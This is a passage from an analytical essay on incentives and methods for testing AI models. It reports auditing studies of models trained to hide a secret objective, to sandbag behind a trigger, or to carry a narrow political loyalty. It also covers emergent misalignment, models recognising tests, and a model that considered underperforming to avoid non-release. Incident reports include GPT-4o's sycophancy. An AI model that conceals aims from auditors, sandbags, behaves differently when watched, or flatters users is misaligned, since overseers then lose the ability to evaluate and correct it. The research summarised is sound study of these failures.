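With an even revenue split and no rules, the developer and the deployer each contribute 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. If the developer contributed nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and the developer would get half the revenue from a product at that level. Under a rule that requires the deployer to reach 0.38, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the deployer to supply the whole 0.38. The developer's share of the revenue drops from 0.25 to 0.19, but it saves 0.0625 in costs and comes out slightly ahead. The table applies the same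 formulas to other rules, keeping the even split.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues' own worked example uses the floor of 0.49 and lets the two parties choose the revenue split that maximises their combined payoff. The developer then contributes 0.245 and takes about 88% of the revenue. Its payoff nearly doubles, to 0.37, while the deployer only breaks even. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed split that gives both parties some revenue, some floor below the level of safety the product would have without regulation makes it less safe.

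The last row shows their more hopeful result. Without rules, both parties would be better off if both did more, but the deployer moves last and would profit by breaking a promise to do so. A standard that binds both makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this might explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest that it comes more specifically from how deployers behave without regulation. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a rule that forces it to make up a shortfall gives the developer a new opportunity to do less. Tsoy's firms already make up any shortfall from their own target, so a floor below that target changes nothing. The timing of the bargain also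 matters. Tsoy's developer negotiates after it has invested, so it gets a lower fee if it leaves more work to the firms, whereas in the other model the split is fixed before the developer invests.

Which is closer to reality probably depends on how much deployers know about the developer's testing. A hospital that knew how thorough it was could fill the gaps, but one that didn't might run the same pilot regardless, which is more like Laufer and colleagues' deployer.

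### From safety investment to testing

Both models are about investment in safety rather than testing, and they assume that this investment always makes the product safer. A test produces only information. If the developer acts on only half the reports it receives, the $100,000 test in the first example is worth $400,000 to the deployers instead of $800,000.

Some conclusions still carry over. A developer that pays for all the testing but gets only part of the benefit will probably test too little. A rule that makes deployers test may also lead the developer to test less, if it expects them to catch the flaws it leaves. But deployers can't take over all the developer's work, since most have only black-box access and none can retrain a model whose weights the developer keeps.

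The result about competing firms does not carry over to base faults that a deployer reports. In Tsoy's model, a firm's extra training improves only its own product. When a deployer reports a base fault and the developer fixes it, every rival's product improves too, so the deployer gains no advantage over them from the testing it paid for. Competition should therefore encourage a scribe firm to test its templates, and perhaps to find base faults and quietly work around them, but it gives the firm little reason to report them.

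### Reputation, fees and public money

A developer may also test to protect its reputation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three commercial motives for safety research: reputation, regulation and the chance to make models more useful. Reputation gives a developer the most reason to test for embarrassing faults that people can trace to its model. It gives less reason to test for errors like a wrong medicine in a clinical note, since the patient may not know which company's model wrote the note.

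Public test results could strengthen this motive. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests that published safety scores would let users choose between services and put competitive pressure on companies. But developers may improve what the scores measure and neglect the rest. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which benchmarks and customers value different things. When the evaluator kept its test questions private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, not a forecast.

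A company that sells testing can solve part of the sharing problem by charging many customers for the same work. If it sold the $100,000 test to 20 deployers for $6,000 each, both it and the deployers would profit. But it has to keep the findings from non-customers, or few will pay, and once the developer has fixed the fault, the company has nothing left to sell. Buyers also can't easily tell whether a report that lists no faults reflects a sound model or poor testing.

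An evaluator that sells to the developer does not need to find 20 customers but has a conflict of interest, as Dave and colleagues point out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that evaluating on developers' terms also narrows the purpose of the evaluation to what developers want to know.

Public funding deals with free riding most directly. In the first example, a levy of $2,000 on each deployer would pay for the test, and nobody could opt out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes publicly funded evaluation institutes, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test. Such an institute could search for faults that affect everyone slightly. It would still have to choose which of thousands of uses to test, and it would know less than the hospital about medical notes.

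### Who pays when the fault does harm

Liability can give a party a reason to test by making it pay for other people's losses. Varian shows that, when reliability depends on total effort, the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply should bear the full cost of that failure. That party is usually the developer for a base fault and the scribe firm for a bad template. Under this rule, however, a deployer that expects full compensation has no financial reason to test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that, where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little.

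Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fee. The developer charges more to cover its new risk, and everyone's investment and profit stay the same. This result requires each firm to negotiate its own fee and both sides to understand the risk. A small scribe firm that accepts standard terms does neither, so in practice it probably matters who is liable. Adding new liability has two opposing effects in the model. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the technology less profitable, which discourages investment. Tsoy expects the first effect to dominate when investment can prevent most of the cost.

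A new European law will expose both parties to more liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but need not show that anyone was careless. According to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*, the maker of a finished product, the maker of a component inside it and a company that substantially modifies the product may each be liable. An injured patient might therefore have a claim against the scribe firm and, if the model counts as a component, against its developer. The hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive, because only natural persons can claim.

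Insurers have some of the same motive to pay for testing as a large deployer. An insurer that covered 30 of the 50 deployers in the first example would save an expected $480,000 by paying for the $100,000 test. Insurers that sell policies for AI errors often simulate how likely those errors are. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes this as a de facto audit.

But a shared model also makes insurance harder to sell, since one fault in the base model could produce thousands of claims at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who calls this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Many insurers are trying to avoid this risk instead of testing for it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.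 An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, which then has more reason to test but still can't recover the value that others get from its findings.

### Whether the developer wants to know

A developer usually benefits from hearing about a fault before release, when it can still change the training or delay the launch without a public correction. After release, a report may oblige it to retrain the model, warn customers and explain why its own tests missed the problem. If a fault costs deployers $1 million, but repairing it would cost the developer $600,000 and recover only $500,000 in fees, the developer has no commercial reason to make the repair. It may then prefer that nobody looks for the fault, or that anyone who finds it stays quiet.

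Liability law can either encourage or discourage a developer from learning about faults. Where liability depends on carelessness, a claimant can use a report the developer ignored as evidence, so the developer may prefer not to receive one. Under the European directive, the developer can be liable for a defect it never knew about, which makes ignorance less attractive. Courts will also be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if it refuses. That gives the developer a reason to fix the faults it has on record, but also to be careful about what it records.

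## Experiments: what outside testers can find with different kinds of access

Testers may achieve little if they can't see enough of the model, even when they have a good reason to look and the developer is willing to listen. To study how much access matters, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask other people or AI systems to find it. Ordinary testing can't show this, because nobody knows which faults the tests missed.

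### Four teams and a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, even when those scores are wrong. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's replies during training, and it can make errors such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate.

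The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such errors. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it began to exploit others it had only read about. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the model's aim. The fourth had only ordinary access through an interface and did not find it.

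The successful teams could find the answer in several ways. They could search the training data, which contained the invented documents. They could also use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label, and look for pieces connected with reward models. The study also introduced a technique in which the tester makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training not to reveal the answer has less effect.

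The fourth team could see odd replies, but chocolate in a recipe looks like an isolated quirk unless something links it to the other quirks. The documents and the internal activity supplied that link. But this was only one team, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. The training data also contained an explicit description of the answer, which would rarely be the case for a fault that arose by accident.

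*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internal activity). Even with this deep access, it found the aim in only 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

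### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviours in copies of one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included constant flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two versions of the model on documents that described it, as in the earlier game, and two on conversations that showed it. One version in each pair was trained more strongly against confessing than the other.

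The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In each experiment, it could chat with the target and had at most one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool, in addition to chat | What the tester must be able to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Send messages and read replies | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Send messages and read replies | 30.9% |
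| Many generated openings that the model must continue as its own reply | Write the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Many generated prompts for the user's side of the conversation | Control the conversation format | 53.2% |
| Many generated raw texts for the model to continue | Switch off the conversation format | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Alter its internal activity | 22.3% |

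The three best tools don't require the weights, and Sheshadri and colleagues count them as black-box. But a commercial chat interface may not let a customer write the start of a reply or switch off the conversation format. A scribe firm with such an interface has access closer to that in the first row than in the fifth, although both rows describe black-box access.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. On document-trained models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Models trained on conversations and then strongly trained not to confess were the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2%. No tool beat chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points. The first audit game used document training, so it may have made deep access look more useful than it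 usually is.

The results also varied by behaviour. One model showed a bias against AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. Chat alone found this in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8, and generated reply openings in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an ordinary customer would be unlikely to see the behaviour. No white-box tool helped to find it, but making the model write the user's messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

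The agent often failed to use helpful evidence from its tools. For one model trained to cheat on impossible programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of their runs, agents with the raw-text tool never used it. A stronger investigator would probably make better use of the tools, so these rates understate what testers could do with the same access today.

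### Models that hide an ability or a loyalty

Some faults are hard to find even with access to the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, although the red team gave two of them suspicious habits such as switching languages mid-answer.

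The blue team had the weights from the start, but it could not train the models for the first 160 person-hours. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its errors looked genuine.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Cedar performed far better after training on a single correct answer, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The team also correctly judged one of the harmless models to be harmless, but it reversed its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger. It finished with two of five correct, slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin flips. Lack of time was part of the problem, since the team never ran the training test on the task where the second sandbagger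 underperformed. But some harmless models also improved with training, so improvement alone does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, but only if this would help one particular politician. In new conversations that met the condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time. Auditors using five standard black-box techniques never found it without knowing which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they did know the politician, each technique succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on the three main models.

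An AI monitor that read the training data did better. It could pick out planted examples even after the researchers diluted them, although it became less precise. A developer that keeps its training data can therefore search for this kind of fault more effectively than any customer.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because no tester can try every input. A tester who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by guessing. Attacks developed this way on open models had also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

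A model's internal activity may also give evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the internal activity whether a user has revealed herself to be liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to tailor its answers to her politics. A tester with black-box access could only collect examples and hope they were representative.

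In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated, but accepted that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the argument most directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied a tester's access, number of queries and computing power together, and found that the best combination depended on the question.

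To measure how differently a small classifier treated two groups, testers mainly needed more queries and a larger analysis program. More queries usually reduced the measurement error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant makes more errors for patients with certain accents should therefore ask for more notes before asking for the model's weights.

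Access mattered far more when a dishonest developer returned the classifier's answer to a different input. With only yes-or-no answers, the detector did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. It did better with the score behind each answer, and better still with access to the model's internal layers.

Goyal and colleagues tested detectors for lies told by large language models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the benefit of internal access came from a single layer, the one nearest the output. A detector with 100 replies and that layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 replies and no internal layers scored 0.90. With 3,000 replies and that layer, the score rose to 0.98. A developer could thus give auditors much of what they need without revealing the whole model. However, detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on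 the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds.

These experiments support Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access cannot rule out a carefully hidden fault, but they complicate the rest of their case. Taylor's blue team couldn't rule one out even with the weights, and in *AuditBench* the best black-box tools found more than the white-box ones. Ordinary chat reliably revealed flattery and self-promotion, because those behaviours show up in ordinary replies. Among the deeper kinds of access, the training data and permission to train the model were often the most useful.

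### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can bring back a harmful ability that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Auditors who are allowed to fine-tune a model can therefore look for such abilities. Casper and colleagues add that deployers fine-tune models for their own products, so auditors can also check how this changes a model's behavior.

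Betley, Tan and colleagues, who did not work at OpenAI, made a surprising discovery of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, on 6,000 programming exchanges in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so 20% is not an estimate for everyday use.

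The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. This suggests the model had learned something from the assistant's deception of the user. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would probably have noticed nothing.

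OpenAI followed this up with access the original team did not have. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after such training. They found several patterns associated with undesirable characters, of which a "toxic persona" influenced the behaviour most. They could use this pattern to predict whether a model would become misaligned, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the change. They also produced the effect with other training data and methods.

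GPT-4o did not behave this way as sold, so no amount of black-box testing of the unmodified model would have revealed the problem. But any deployer who fine-tuned the model could have run into it, so in that sense it is a base fault. If the scribe firm fine-tunes its model on old consultation notes, it should then check the model's other behavior as well as whether the notes have improved.

The outsiders uploaded examples and received access to a modified copy of GPT-4o, without ever seeing its weights. Casper and colleagues had cited this kind of service as a way for outsiders to run a white-box procedure without being able to copy the model. Whether auditors get such access depends on the terms companies offer.

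### Checking which model a host is running

A tester may also need to know whether two services run the same model. If a host has changed the weights or runs them badly, a hospital could blame the developer for the host's mistake. Comparing one reply from each service isn't enough to tell, because the same model can give different replies to the same prompt.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many replies at once. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the host, then counts the positions at which pairs of replies have the same character or token. The statistic is

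(average match within the trusted replies) + (average match within the host's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

Suppose two trusted replies match in 12 places on average, and so do two of the host's replies, but a trusted reply and a host's reply match in only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both services ran the same model, the statistic would be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can mix all the replies, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this a thousand times. If hardly any of the random divisions give a value as high as 6, the services probably differ.

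In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights with less numerical precision to save money, and watermarks, which leave a statistical trace in the text. The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 produced a different distribution of replies than the weights Meta had published. Some services' replies differed from the published model's as much as a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they shared nothing with any of the companies before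 publication.

A difference is not necessarily a fault, since a host may have chosen another setting on purpose. On programming tasks, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. Only tests on the deployer's own task will show whether the change does harm.

The method also has weaknesses that a dishonest host could exploit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it on hosts that randomly mixed replies from a substitute model with genuine ones. With smaller models in reduced precision, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near the 5% false-alarm rate. Differences in the software that runs the model could also produce false results.

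Newer tests are better suited to detecting partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. Substitution adds such replies, while an honest change of settings tends to shift all the replies a little. The test detected low rates of substitution with few queries and kept false alarms under control across honest hosts.

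*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed. If a host diverts a fraction ε of requests, and each diverted reply gives itself away with probability q, a tester needs about

ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries to reduce the chance of missing it to δ. If the host diverts 5% of requests and half of the substitute's replies give it away, 120 queries are enough for a 95% chance of detection. But q can be very small for reduced precision, depending on the model and the test questions.

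Some resellers appear to make much cruder substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned replies that matched the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Anyone who tested GPT-5 through that service would have been testing a different company's model.

If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders have no trusted copy to test the service against, so they can only compare its current replies with its earlier ones. This would still help the hospital, which needs to know whether the model has changed since its pilot.

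Such monitoring can be very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a single letter and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In their experiments, the test could detect one step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test. They monitored 189 services for over four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 services at one host, Fireworks.

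Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without them. At the lowest randomness setting, a model gives the same first token almost every time, unless two tokens are nearly tied. The tester searches for inputs that produce such a tie and sends them again later. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so one of the two tokens disappears from the replies. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier black-box methods.

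Developers of open-weight models have a reason to help with these checks, because users may blame them for a host's errors. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announces a free tool that lets users compare a host's scores with the developer's official results for its Kimi models. The tool can detect a badly configured host, but not a fault in the original weights, which would affect both sets of scores.

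None of these methods identifies the cause of a change, because new weights, a software update and a hidden instruction may all look the same from outside.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find with white-box tools than behaviours that emerge gradually from ordinary training. But Taylor's red team trained its models to fool the testers, so those faults were probably better hidden than accidental ones would be.

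Testers in these games also know more than they would in practice. Every *AuditBench* model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator is not penalised for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one. False alarms matter much more when most models are clean. Suppose that 5 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and that a tester flags 60% of the faulty models but also 30% of the clean ones. The tester will flag about 31 models, only three of them faulty. Taylor's game, which included harmless models, gives a better idea of this risk than *AuditBench* does.

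A more basic limit is that researchers can only plant faults they can imagine and describe. They might never think of the tendency to drop the word "stopped" from a medical note, for example. The success rates are useful for comparing tools on the same models, but they don't show what fraction of a commercial model's natural faults an outsider would find.

### When the model recognises the test

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better because of it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose there is an even chance that a coding model is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, and it behaves the same in tests as in normal use, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1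 in 20,000.

But if a misaligned model always recognises a test and behaves well in it, the clean result leaves the odds even. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only about 100 of the tests provide evidence, and there is still a 27% chance that the model is misaligned. Better disguised tests would reduce this figure faster than more tests of the same recognisable kind.

Kovařík and colleagues cite an early case from Claude 3.7, a 2025 model. During a test, it reasoned that a high biology score would prevent its release and considered giving wrong answers. It then guessed that this was a test of its ethics and answered correctly. The case is ambiguous because the model behaved well for a reason that might not apply outside a test.

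Automated audits can be easy to distinguish from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how well coding audits by Petri passed for real interactions, and the average was 4.6%. When they gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code, the average rose to 32.8%. The target models did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits, so the low realism may not have distorted the earlier results much.

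Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, got a different result with a similar method. When they gave the auditor a real codebase, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale for one pair of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored close to the minimum with or without the codebase. The codebase may have restricted the auditor's choice of scenarios, so the lower scores don't prove that the targets behaved better. Giving the auditor records of the target's earlier cheating raised scores, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the benchmark that the records came from was enough to produce most of this increase. Two evaluators with the same access and the same program could therefore reach very different conclusions about one model.

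*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes a white-box check for this problem. Auditors would train a classifier to distinguish tests from real use based on the model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the model has information it could use to behave differently, even if it has never done so in front of an auditor. So evaluators have reason to want internal access even when black-box tests find nothing wrong.

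An outside evaluator has to simulate a realistic hospital, but a deployer such as the scribe firm already has the real instructions, templates and tools. If patients' consent and privacy rules allow, the firm can replay last month's transcripts and compare the new notes with the versions doctors corrected. The model would have little evidence in the input that it was being tested.

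## Incident reports: faults that users found after the developer's tests had passed

Audit games test whether people can find faults that researchers have planted. Companies often find naturally occurring faults by investigating users' complaints. Some then publish a postmortem, an engineering account of what failed, how they found it and what they changed.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic, 2025

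Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checks changes to its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try out each change and release it to a small group first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that these checks missed in August 2025.

In early August, some users complained of worse replies, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

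| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, reaching the last host by 18 September | Worse replies, often for a whole conversation |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

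The first bug sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

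The third bug was in the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. An error in the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made this method leave out the most probable token. Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. Its engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding the compiler error.

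In its early weeks, the first bug would have been hard to detect with a benchmark, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and misrouting halves the chance of a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score falls by about 0.3 points on average, well within the chance variation of about 1.3 points. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to detect if someone is running the benchmark on the live service at the time. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but not continuously on its production servers. It also found that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still end in a pass.

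Users' reports seemed to contradict each other because the bugs affected different models at different rates. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that someone whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next message. One user could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. The first bug had little effect on customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and the other two had none. A customer with accounts at two hosts might have used the tests for differences between hosts to show that the weights weren't the cause.

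Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the faults.

Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on live servers, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading more of people's conversations.

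The three bugs appeared after release and the model's weights were sound, so none was a fault in the model itself that testing had missed. A scribe firm using the affected servers would still have had worse notes, and no test it ran before choosing the model could have detected the bugs.

### Claude Code, 2026

The complaints that began in March 2026 sounded much like those of the previous summer but had a different cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the company's own products. The model weights had not changed, and the API that other companies pay for worked normally. The faults were in applications that Anthropic, the model's developer, had also deployed.

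All three changes had passed internal tests. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. It reversed the change on 7 April.

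On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be deleted again at every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things, and users saw forgetfulness and repetition. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and a period of use by staff. The company fixed it on 10 April.

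The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in quality, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the bug's cause took more than a week.

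InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Her analysis was more systematic than most complaints. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described fit the causes the company found.

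Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version, and that it will run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also plans to release risky changes more gradually. In a later check, its Opus 4.7 model found the reasoning bug when it could see the related code as well as the faulty code, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Automated review might therefore have caught the bug if Opus 4.7 had been available in March.

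Users couldn't easily tell from Claude Code alone whether the model or the product had become worse. A programmer could have checked by sending the same task directly to the model through the paid API. The 2026 problem would have disappeared in that test, but the August 2025 problem might have remained. Companies that built products with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, were less likely to avoid the 2026 faults because the changes affected the kit too.

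### Flattery and goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o contained a base fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the tests. The company tested the new version on questions about mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety checks, mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and had experienced staff talk with the model. Finally, it tried the update on a small number of ChatGPT users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

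The update did well on the question sets, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But nobody explicitly identified sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the staff's vague concerns against the good results and decided to release the update.

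OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made it clear that the model was endorsing people's doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany each conversation, which reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

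OpenAI believes the flattery came from several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in it. The training and the test probably shared a blind spot, as two similar testers do in the theory of software diversity. Staff conversations, a different method, did reveal something.

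OpenAI therefore partly noticed this fault but did not act on it. An outside tester's report that the model felt odd would have added little to what OpenAI had already heard, but measuring how often the model flattered users, compared with the previous version, might have changed the decision. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. It also plans to offer some updates to volunteers first and to announce even subtle updates.

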